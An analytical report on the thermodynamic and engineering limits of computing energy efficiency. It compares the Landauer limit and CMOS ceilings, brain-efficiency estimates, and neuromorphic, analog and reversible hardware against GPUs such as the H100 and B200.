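Experiments support the figure. In 2012, physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit, and four years later another team flipped a tiny magnet using 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, less than 50% above the limit. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes several objections, but they mostly concern what the principle explains. For example, some critics argue that it follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which would make it less fundamental but wouldn't change the limit.

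The limit applies to ordinary computing because most logic gates lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) makes the same point about OR and XOR gates.

The minimum heat a whole computation must release depends on what it overwrites. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design study for robot chips, applies this to a program that repeatedly replaces its current state with the next one. The program loses only the information about the old state that the new state doesn't contain, so if the old state can always be worked out from the new one, the minimum is zero. The study therefore gives no number for this limit and bases its energy floor on transistor switching instead.

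### Why reliable, fast switching costs more

A bit stays in place because an energy barrier separates its two states. Heat makes the atoms and electrons in a chip jostle constantly, and occasionally they push a bit over the barrier. For a barrier of height E, the chance of an error is roughly

probability of error = e^(–E / kT)

With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the probability of an error is one half, so the cell would store no information. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Limiting errors to one a day would require a barrier of about 55 kT, or 2.3 × 10^-19 joules, which is 80 times the Landauer limit.

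A circuit could in principle recover most of that energy, which is the aim of reversible computing. Conventional chips instead let the stored charge drain away and lose its energy as heat.

In *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, Chen and Limmer (2026) calculated how much heat erasing a bit releases in a model of two common kinds of memory. One kind, DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Real devices set the control voltage to zero at once, which turns the capacitor's whole energy, CV²/2, into heat if the bit was a 1 and releases almost no heat if it was a 0, for an average of CV²/4. For the small capacitor in the model, charged to about 0.08 volts, that is 22 kT, or 32 times the Landauer limit. At about 1 volt, closer to current practice, the same formula gives nearly 6,000 times the limit.

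When Chen and Limmer lowered the voltage gradually, the capacitor stayed in balance with it, and the more slowly they erased the bit, the less heat it released. When they allowed too little time for the capacitor to drain, about half of the erasures failed. The other kind of memory, SRAM, uses energy all the time to hold its state, so erasing it very slowly also wastes energy, and the total energy used is lowest at an intermediate speed.

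### Why charging wires costs more again

Long wires hold far more charge than a single transistor. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects estimates of the energy that different steps use in modern chips. The last column of the table below gives each estimate as a multiple of the Landauer limit.

| Step | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
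|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from external memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

Smaller transistors use less energy, but a wire's capacitance per millimetre hardly changes as chips shrink, and Ho and colleagues found no meaningful change in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. The total length of wire on a chip, however, has grown to kilometres. One study they cite found that wires already accounted for about half of switching energy in 2004, and Ho and colleagues think the share has risen since.

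### The ceiling, term by term

Earlier estimates of the limit for chips mostly ignored the wires. Ho and colleagues gave them a term of their own:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They chose a range for each quantity and based the calculation on 4-bit arithmetic, because short numbers need the least energy.

| Quantity | Lowest energy | Highest energy |
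|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Ho and colleagues estimate the energy per switch by taking the Landauer limit and multiplying it by 10 to 100 for reliability. They give the limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT rather than the correct kT ln 2. The error makes no practical difference because it is much smaller than the range of their estimate.

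Ho and colleagues based their range for the number of switches on a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors after some trimming. Typically only a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in a given cycle, so their minimum is 30. Their maximum allows for control circuits. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, and they guess that at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic. That is roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need, so they multiply 300 by ten to get a maximum of 3,000.

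The high value for capacitance is today's. Better insulation between wires could reduce it to a quarter of that at best, so the low value, a tenth of today's, is optimistic. Wire length depends on how small transistors can get. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the spacing between transistor gates in the most advanced manufacturing. They assumed that this ratio would hold as gates move closer together. In an industry roadmap, the projected spacing falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives the upper length. The lower length assumes a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, based on the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a transistor charges one wire each time it switches.

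Voltage matters most for the wires because it is squared in the formula. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Other studies find that real circuits are most efficient at around 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages they run more slowly and leak current for longer during each operation.

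If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10^-17. The total is about 1.1 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Leaving out the wires would about double the estimated efficiency.

The printed range for the wires alone is 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, but the inputs give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The error shouldn't affect the final estimate, which comes directly from the inputs.

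### What the simulation found

The true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, so Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity and calculates the result. Every order of magnitude within a range was equally likely. Some of the quantities may depend on one another, but nobody knows how, so the researchers also tried random links between them, which widened the spread of the results.

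The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits. This is about half the value calculated from the midpoint of each range, because a high sampled value for either term is enough to make the total energy high. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many gates as a 4-bit one. Dividing the 4-bit estimate by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 16 bits, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. Ho and colleagues interpret this as a 50% chance that progress within the current design will stop before efficiency improves roughly 200-fold. The B200 has already achieved part of that gain, and the ceiling is about 130 times its peak efficiency.

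The divisor of 16 used to convert the 4-bit ceiling to 16 bits may be too large, since a B200 is only four times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16. If the ceiling also differed by a factor of four, it would be 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 16 bits, or about 840 times the H100's efficiency. At 4 bits, the ceiling is about 520 times the B200's peak efficiency and 310 times Rubin's.

Even the lower 16-bit ceiling leaves room for very large computations. Ho and colleagues calculate that a training run using as much energy as the world did in 2021 could perform about 10^35 operations, roughly ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training took. The ceiling would affect costs sooner. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became much cheaper to make, electricity would be a larger part of the cost of computing, and the efficiency ceiling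 would limit how far that cost could fall.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's omissions make little difference. For an instant during each switch, current can flow straight from the power supply to ground, which Ho and colleagues estimate adds at most 50%. The model also ignores leakage, because newer transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel leak so little that an H100 would lose only about a hundredth of a watt in total. If its transistors leaked as much as older designs did, the chip would lose 520 of its rated 700 watts.

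Leaving out memory matters more. The wire lengths are for connections inside an arithmetic unit, so the ceiling doesn't cover fetching data from outside the chip. At the 16-bit ceiling, one operation would take 3.4 × 10^-15 joules. Fetching a 16-bit number at today's 5 × 10^-12 joules per bit would take as much energy as about 23,000 such operations. Unless memory improves as well, a chip near the ceiling would use most of its energy to move data. The ceiling also assumes full utilisation and excludes the rest of the data centre, so it is comparable with a data-sheet figure, not with efficiency in real use.

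Ho and colleagues also limit the model to digital chips that represent data as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switching operation as heat. It excludes analog circuits, optical links, computing inside memory, carbon nanotubes and reversible logic, any of which might exceed the ceiling.

### Converting erasures into operations

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, estimates what chips could do if they reached the Landauer limit itself. It starts from 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Adding a little for intermediate steps brings the total to about 10, which gives

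3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 that Forethought gives for current hardware.

The allowance for intermediate steps is too small for a conventional circuit. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues used has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. An 8-bit version of the same layout has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. Each AND gate outputs one bit and each adder two, so the circuit produces 176 bits per multiplication and overwrites them all during the next. At 176 erasures per operation, the limit falls to 2 × 10^18 operations per joule.

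Reliability lowers the result again, to 2.5 × 10^16, if each erasure dissipates 80 times the Landauer limit, as it does in a reliable switch that throws away its energy. The ceiling from the simulation is about 20 times lower, at 1.2 × 10^15 for 8 bits, and wires and control circuits can account for most of that gap. Forethought's figure is therefore far beyond what better versions of today's chips could reach. Forethought's note itself allows for only about two orders of magnitude of progress within the current design, an estimate it takes from Ho and colleagues.

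Ten erasures isn't a strict minimum either. If a chip keeps the weight and the input after a multiply-accumulate, it can recover the old running total by subtracting their product, so with whole numbers the step loses no information. The Landauer limit alone can't set a maximum number of operations per joule, because a cleverer design could always erase less.

### The floor for a token

The same choice explains a much larger gap in "Photons = Tokens". Litowitz and colleagues calculate the least energy needed to produce one token of text. They assign each token 12 bits of information, multiply by kT ln 2 and get 3.4 × 10^-20 joules. A real token takes about 1.8 joules, so they conclude that AI hardware is 10^19 to 10^20 times less efficient than the limit.

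This floor counts only the bits in the output and leaves out the computation needed to produce them. Litowitz and colleagues mention that a token takes on the order of 10^12 operations, and that these explain part of the gap. Counting the bits erased in those operations gives a very different floor.

| Basis of the floor | Joules per token | Real use as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bits of output | 3.4 × 10^-20 | 5 × 10^19 |
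| 10^12 operations, 10 erasures each | 2.9 × 10^-8 | 6 × 10^7 |
| 10^12 operations at the 8-bit ceiling for conventional chips | 8.5 × 10^-4 | 2,100 |

The first floor would apply to any way of writing text, but it doesn't help engineers. The third is the most useful for predicting what better conventional chips could do with today's models. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats limits on the Landauer scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", and argues that comparisons are meaningful only if it is explicit what they count.

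### Whether the brain is near a limit

In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already fairly close to a physical limit. Cannell disputes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from that limit.

Cannell's main argument is about wires. The essay treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the size of an electron's wave, and assumes that a signal must spend the energy of one reliable bit on each tile. At 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) per bit, rounded down to 10^-19 joules, a signal needs at least 10^-13 joules per millimetre. Real wires on chips use about that much. The brain has around 10^9 metres of nerve fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, which the essay assumes carries 10 bits a second on average:

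10^18 nm × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 J = 1 watt

With less reliable signals, the minimum would be about 0.1 watts. The brain spends at most a few watts on signalling, so Cannell concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

In a second argument, Cannell treats a synapse as an analog device that represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. Because of random noise, 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, which use roughly 10^-15 joules per event. At 10^14 to 10^15 events a second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

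A reply on the forum LessWrong, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that these are limits of engineering, not thermodynamics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer doesn't have to lose the barrier's energy. It also doesn't have to multiply with analog signals. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 16 erasures, or 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

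Cannell responded that the claim had always been about conventional computers, which do lose this energy, and agreed that the essay should have said so more consistently. This settles the argument about thermodynamics, but the wire estimate could still be right for conventional hardware.

A prize contest tested that estimate. The organiser's report, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, quotes the physicist Steven Byrnes's case against the tiles. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. The parts of the wire never hold separate bits, so no bit passes from tile to tile and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each of them. Another entry calculated the losses in 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts on the way, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second:

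0.906 W / (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 10^5 mm) = 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre

That is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10^-14 joules. Such a cable would not fit on a chip, so the example shows that the figure is not a law of nature, but it may still hold as a rule of thumb for tiny wires. The organiser had given a talk supporting Cannell's view but became much more sceptical, and now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

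The formula for the energy needed to charge a wire shows why Cannell's number looked right. At 1 volt, a millimetre of chip wire takes 2 × 10^-13 joules, close to the tile estimate. But the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts, about the size of a nerve impulse, the wire takes only 2 × 10^-15 joules. A spike in Lennie's human axon takes about 2 × 10^-13 joules of ATP per millimetre, using the revised sodium figure. That is about 100 times as much as a chip wire would use at a similar voltage, mainly because the axon's thin membrane stores far more charge per millimetre. So the brain's way of sending a signal isn't close to the best possible, even among conventional methods.

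Neurons look much further from the Landauer limit itself. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put a neuron's energy use per bit at 10^7 times the limit, or more than 10^9 times counting the effect of inhibitory inputs. Levy and Calvert's later factor of 10^8 lies between the two. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, and points to cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

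The physicist David Wolpert suggests in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that the brain uses so much energy that natural selection must have strongly favored efficiency. But evolution could only work with living cells, and the best design made of cells may still be far from the physical limit.

### Two limits for the same brain

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reach the opposite conclusion. They calculate an efficiency of 79% by dividing a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts by the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication.

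The 2.37 watts comes from their estimate that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second on 64-bit numbers. If each operation erases two such numbers, or 128 bits, then at body temperature the minimum power is

6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 3.0 × 10^-21 J = 2.4 watts

Both inputs are very high. The number of operations is the maximum from a theoretical model in which small spheres of neurons store information in long, repeating patterns of activity. A synapse stores only a few bits, so nothing suggests that neurons work with 64-bit numbers. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations a second, with Forethought's 10 erasures for each, gives

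10^15 × 10 × 3.0 × 10^-21 J = 0.00003 watts

This is 30 microwatts, about 80,000 times less. The lower rate of operations accounts for a factor of about 6,000 and the smaller number of erasures for a factor of about 13.

| Operations per second | Erasures per operation | Landauer limit | 3 watts as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10^18, Ma and Guo's higher estimate | 128 | 2.4 W | 1.3 |
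| 1.72 × 10^18, Ma and Guo's lower estimate | 128 | 0.65 W | 4.6 |
| 10^15, Carlsmith's best guess | 10 | 30 µW | 100,000 |
| 5.3 × 10^13, synaptic events in the cortex | 10 | 1.6 µW | 1.9 million |

Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference, but they also take its closeness to 3 watts as support for their model. This support is weak, because their second method of counting operations gives an efficiency of 22% instead of 79%, and any model with enough operations would come out near the limit. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan thought it most likely that the signals passing between synapses account for most of the brain's computation. He said one would have to assume something very different to get close to the Landauer limit.

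The 30-microwatt figure is better supported, though it also depends on treating the brain's work as 8-bit arithmetic. By that figure, the brain is about five orders of magnitude from the limit, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's estimate of six than to Cannell's estimate of one.

Cannell and his critics disagree less about conventional chips than their argument suggests. His essay puts the graphics chips of 2021 one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. A simulation by Ho and colleagues, one of whom won a prize for arguing against Cannell, puts the H100 about 2.3 orders of magnitude from its limit. The simulation's ceiling for 8-bit operations is 30 to 300 times the cortex's 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 synaptic events per joule. If one synaptic event is worth one operation, conventional chips have room to pass the cortex in peak arithmetic efficiency, but the energy used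 to move data could take up much of that lead.

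## Judging hardware that could pass that ceiling

The leading neuromorphic and analog chips peak at about 10^13 operations per joule, roughly a hundredth of the estimated ceiling of 1.2 × 10^15 for conventional chips at 8 bits. In tests that counted the whole system's energy use, neuromorphic hardware often used about half as much as conventional hardware. Reversible computing could in theory pass the ceiling by recovering energy that ordinary chips turn into heat, but it has to run slowly to do so.

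### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips copy two features of the brain. They keep memory beside the circuits that use it, which saves the energy of fetching weights from outside the chip. They also compute only when a spike arrives, which saves the energy of doing arithmetic on silent inputs. Neither feature reduces the energy needed to switch a transistor. A digital neuromorphic chip still charges its wires and discards the charge, so it faces much the same limit per operation as any other CMOS chip. It has to gain its advantage by doing fewer operations and moving less data.

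The size of that advantage depends on which energy researchers count. Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring*, used Intel's Loihi 2 chip to detect faults in a toy car from its sound. Loihi 2 used 126 times less dynamic energy, the extra energy hardware uses while working, than an Nvidia V100S graphics chip. In total, it used about half as much energy, 4.6 millijoules per sound sample compared with 9.5 for the V100S. Idle power made up almost all of the 16.2 watts the Loihi board drew, and the board held 16 chips although the network would fit on one.

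The total for Loihi 2 includes receiving data over a network cable, while the total for the V100S excludes data transfer. With the data already loaded, the Loihi board used 0.82 millijoules, about 12 times less than the V100S. The same experiment therefore supports a saving of 2, 12 or 126 times. Nesbit and colleagues project that a single-chip board would save more energy, but they have not measured one.

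The V100S was also a weak baseline, because the network has only about 290,000 weights and the graphics chip processed one sample at a time. It performed about 6 × 10^7 operations per joule, thousands of times fewer than AI hardware achieves in normal use. Spikes saved few operations, since Loihi 2 still carried out about 300,000 synaptic operations per sample, roughly one for every weight. Its advantage came from low-power circuits with memory close by.

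Language models are a harder test. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapted model with 370 million weights. Each weight is either zero or a fixed amount above or below zero, so additions replace most multiplications. The model used 405 millijoules per generated token on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Conventional models of similar size used at least 719 millijoules per token on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices.

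That is a saving of 1.8 times, but the Loihi system left out the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, and the output layer alone would need seven more chips. Its model also averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for one of the models on the Jetson. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of that difference to training. Loihi 2 lost its advantage when the task was reading long texts instead of writing. On texts of 16,000 tokens, an H100 running the same 370-million-weight model used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2.

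The team had estimated from a test of one chip that the full system would use 59 millijoules per generated token, but it used 405, about seven times as much. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) estimates that a version with fewer active neurons would use 5.4 times less energy per generated token. Applied to the 405 millijoules, that would give about 75. Because the earlier estimate was so far off, this one is too uncertain to use in a forecast until someone has run the model on the chips.

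Measuring energy at the wall socket avoids most arguments about what to include. *FeNN* (2025) describes a processor for spiking networks built on a reprogrammable chip. When recognising spoken digits, the processor used about half as much energy as a Jetson's graphics processor. Most of the electricity went to running the two machines' desktop operating systems, but the ratio stayed about the same after the researchers subtracted that share.

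Larger savings come from tiny devices that work on one stream of data. *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (2026) reports that a drone's navigation network used 3.7 to 8.1 times less dynamic energy on Intel's Kapoho Bay than a conventional version did on a Jetson. In *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026), Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues tested a controller for a brain implant on a chip that draws half a milliwatt. The controller used 28 times less energy per decision than a conventional network on a Jetson. If the Jetson drew 5 watts, about 10,000 times as much power as the chip, it must have made each decision hundreds of times faster. The slower chip is still the right choice for an implant, which has to avoid heating the brain. But the implant's electrical pulses can use as much power as the chip, so a more efficient chip reduces only part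 of the drain on the battery.

| Task | Compared with | Energy counted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting faults by sound | V100S | Dynamic only | 126 times |
| Detecting faults by sound | V100S | Total, data already loaded | 12 times |
| Detecting faults by sound | V100S | Total, with data transfer for Loihi 2 | 2.1 times |
| Writing text | Jetson | System, without token conversion | 1.8 times |
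| Recognising spoken digits | Jetson | Wall socket | About 2 times |
| Steering a drone | Jetson | Dynamic only | 3.7 to 8.1 times |
| Controlling a brain implant | Jetson | Per decision, at very different speeds | 28 times |

Some published ratios mean very little. *GelNeuro* (2026) reports a 3,800-fold energy reduction for a touch sensor that recognises textures, but the figure is a ratio of power, not energy. It divides the 74.7 watts of a desktop processor by the 19.6 milliwatts of a chip made for small sensors, and a desktop processor is not a realistic alternative for a fingertip.

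### One chip, two kinds of work

SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, can run both spiking and ordinary networks. The review *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* lists it at 6.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, ahead of the H100's 5.65 × 10^12. But the H100 figure is a sparse rate, and its dense rate is about 2.8 × 10^12. The SpiNNaker2 figure assumes that the chip draws 0.72 watts at full speed, while *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 2.2 watts. The best efficiency that paper reports is 2.77 × 10^12 operations per joule, measured at 8 bits in a slower mode with all the data already on the chip. This nearly matches the H100's dense rate, which is impressive for a chip made with much older manufacturing technology, but a B200 reaches 4.5 × 10^12.

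SpiNNaker2 gets that result by multiplying matrices conventionally. Its general-purpose processors simulate spiking neurons in software, and together they can handle about 1.8 billion synaptic events a second. If the chip draws about 1.25 watts while doing this, as it does when all those processors are busy with another program, it handles 1.4 × 10^9 events per joule. Although the chip was designed for spikes, it can do several hundred times as many multiply-accumulates per joule as synaptic events.

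Moving data on and off the chip also uses energy. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 used less energy than a desktop computer's processor or graphics card to simulate a spiking network, but 10 to 100 times more than either to load the data and read out the results.

Spiking software doesn't save energy on ordinary hardware. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a similarly sized version of GPT-2 on the same graphics card. By a rough estimate, the spiking model used 2.8 joules per token and GPT-2 used 0.9. The spiking model drew less power but took four times as long, because the card is built for large matrix multiplications. Saving energy with spikes therefore requires changing the hardware and the software together.

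### Keeping a whole model on the chip

IBM's NorthPole chip spreads memory among its circuits, in a brain-like arrangement, but does not use spikes. Each chip has 224 megabytes of this memory, and a model's weights stay there while the model runs. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running a language model with 8 billion weights on 84 of these chips in six servers. The researchers retrained the model to work with 4-bit weights, and it averaged 56.8 across 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the 16-bit original.

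The six servers drew 10 kilowatts and wrote about 10,000 tokens a second for 28 users, which comes to 1 joule per token. The servers use more than a third of that power even when idle. The system is fast, giving each user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. But in the earlier batching example, an H100 handling 28 requests would also give each one a token about every 3 milliseconds, using only 0.09 joules per token. That estimate covers the chip alone and assumes its memory always runs at full speed. Even if the true figure were several times higher, NorthPole would not use less energy per token.

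NorthPole uses an older manufacturing process than the H100, so a newer version could improve considerably. Its main drawback is that on-chip memory takes up so much space. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 chips in 28 servers, and each server draws power even when idle.

### Analog computing in memory

An analog chip can multiply without any logic gates. It stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it, at a crossing in a grid of wires. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is voltage times conductance, and the currents flowing into the same column add up:

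current in column j = V₁ × G₁ⱼ + V₂ × G₂ⱼ + V₃ × G₃ⱼ + ...

The column currents give the product of a vector and a matrix in one step. This avoids fetching the weights and switching the many transistors in a digital multiplier, so in principle the method can pass the ceiling for conventional chips.

The rest of the computer is usually digital, so the chip has to convert each column's current into a number. In a grid with 256 rows, one conversion can serve 256 multiplications. But suppose the devices hold only 2 bits each and the chip feeds in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time. An 8-bit weight then takes four columns and an 8-bit input takes eight passes, so the same 256 multiplications need 32 conversions. If each conversion takes 2 picojoules, this adds 0.25 picojoules to each multiplication. A B200 uses 0.44 picojoules for a complete 8-bit multiply-accumulate, so conversion alone would take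 more than half as much energy as the B200 uses for the whole operation.

Noise also increases the energy an analog circuit needs for precision. A current of n electrons fluctuates by about √n electrons, so halving the relative noise takes four times as much charge. Once noise is the limit, each extra bit of precision therefore multiplies the circuit's energy use by about four. By comparison, going from 8 bits to 9 makes a digital multiplier only about 27% larger.

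IBM's analog research chip HERMES is less efficient when it computes more precisely. The review *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives its peak as 9.76 × 10^12 operations per joule in a fast, low-precision mode and 2.48 × 10^12 in a more precise mode that takes four readings. The B200's peak at 8 bits falls between the two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HERMES because it uses older manufacturing technology. These are also peak figures for a chip, not measurements of a working AI service.

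According to the review, the memory devices are a bigger obstacle for HERMES than the energy used for conversion. Their conductance varies from one device to the next, and analog circuits drift over time, so a network that works on one chip may be less accurate on another chip, or on the same chip a month later. Olin-Ammentorp recommends that designers look for ways to avoid converting between analog and digital signals altogether.

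Better devices could help with the variation. New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%* describes a device from the University of Cambridge that behaves almost identically from one cycle to the next and from one copy to the next. It switches with a current about a million times lower than some earlier devices need. Switching changes a stored weight, so the low current would matter more for a chip that learns than for one running a trained model, which mostly reads its weights. Even a full 70% saving would improve efficiency by a factor of 3.3, about as much as conventional chips gain in four and a half years at 30% a year.

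### Reversible computing

Reversible computing attacks the loss that sets the ceiling for conventional chips. An ordinary circuit loses CV²/2 as heat each time it charges a wire. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage stays close behind it and little energy is lost in the resistance between them. If the rise takes a time t that is much longer than RC, the resistance times the capacitance, the loss is about

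energy lost = (RC / t) × CV²

To empty the wire, the circuit lowers the voltage just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply for the next operation.

If a millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of 0.2 trillionths of a farad and is charged through a resistance of 500 ohms, RC is a tenth of a nanosecond. If the voltage rises over 1 nanosecond, the loss is a fifth of the usual amount, and over 10 nanoseconds it is a fiftieth. This formula puts no limit on the saving, but two other losses do. Transistors leak current throughout the operation, so slowing it beyond some point uses more energy. The power supply also has to store and return the charge. If it loses a tenth of the energy it handles, the total saving can't exceed tenfold, however slowly the logic runs.

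To get below the Landauer limit, a circuit must avoid erasing information as well as recover charge. An AND gate can't avoid erasing information, but a reversible gate keeps enough of its inputs to reconstruct the rest. A machine built from reversible gates accumulates intermediate results. It can clear them without erasing information by copying the answer and then running the calculation in reverse, which roughly doubles the number of steps. For now, avoiding erasure matters less than recovering charge, because ordinary logic gates use at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

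The harder problem is cost. A reversible circuit that runs ten times slower uses about a tenth of the energy per operation, but it takes ten of them to do the same work in the same time. Replacing a $30,000 H100 with ten slower chips at $30,000 each would add $270,000 to the cost of hardware and save at most $2,700 of the H100's $3,000 electricity bill over five years. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper than today's AI chips, or electricity far scarcer, for the replacement to make sense. A fair test would compare a complete reversible chip, including its power supply, at a stated speed, with a conventional chip that has also been slowed down to save energy.

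### The cost of a full cycle

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, by Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi, shows what we miss if we judge a reversible computer's efficiency only by the heat it releases. It describes a machine that learns n bits about its surroundings by copying them into n bits of blank memory. The copying is reversible because adding each bit to a zero loses no information. If it is done slowly enough, it releases arbitrarily little heat, so the machine can learn arbitrarily many bits per joule.

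The catch is that the machine has used up its blank memory. To learn something new, it has to clear the old contents or get more blank memory from somewhere, and preparing that memory takes energy. Once the accounts include this cost, the Landauer limit returns:

bits learned ≤ heat released / (kT ln 2)

At room temperature, that is at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. The result needs several assumptions:

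- The machine reuses a limited memory, which is on average no more disordered at the end of a cycle than at the start.
- The accounting boundary includes the preparation and upkeep of blank memory.
- Everything happens at one temperature, and the learning process exchanges heat with its surroundings in the way that standard thermodynamics describes.
- The machine's memory and the incoming data change in turn, never at the same instant.

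The same reasoning applies to quantum computers. Their steps between preparation and measurement are reversible, so they need not release heat. But each run must start with the machine's qubits, the quantum version of bits, in a known state. Clearing the results of the previous run's measurements releases heat, and error correction produces many more results to clear. Cooling helps no more than it does with ordinary chips. At 0.02 kelvin, clearing a bit releases 1/15,000 as much heat as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator releases 15,000 joules into the room for every joule it removes.

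This bound limits what a machine learns and retains, not the number of operations it performs, so a reversible machine could still do far more operations per joule than a conventional one. The bound is too far above current performance to affect any current plan. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, and that model could compress a test text of a billion tokens by a further 450 million bits. The gain is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the bound, although compression is only a rough substitute for the quantity in the theory.

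### Tests for a new device

A forecaster needs a way to decide which new devices to take seriously. Four tests rule out most of the impressive ratios.

1. The energy figure covers the whole system. It includes idle power, the host computer, data transfer, signal conversion and any cooling, preferably measured at the wall socket.
2. The device completes a useful task, and the comparison is with the best ordinary hardware for that task. If a data centre could serve many users at once, the conventional chip should run with a full batch.
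3. Both systems reach the same accuracy on the same test. NorthPole meets this condition, but the language model on Loihi 2 does not.
4. A factory can make the device in large numbers, with memory enough for the models people want to run.

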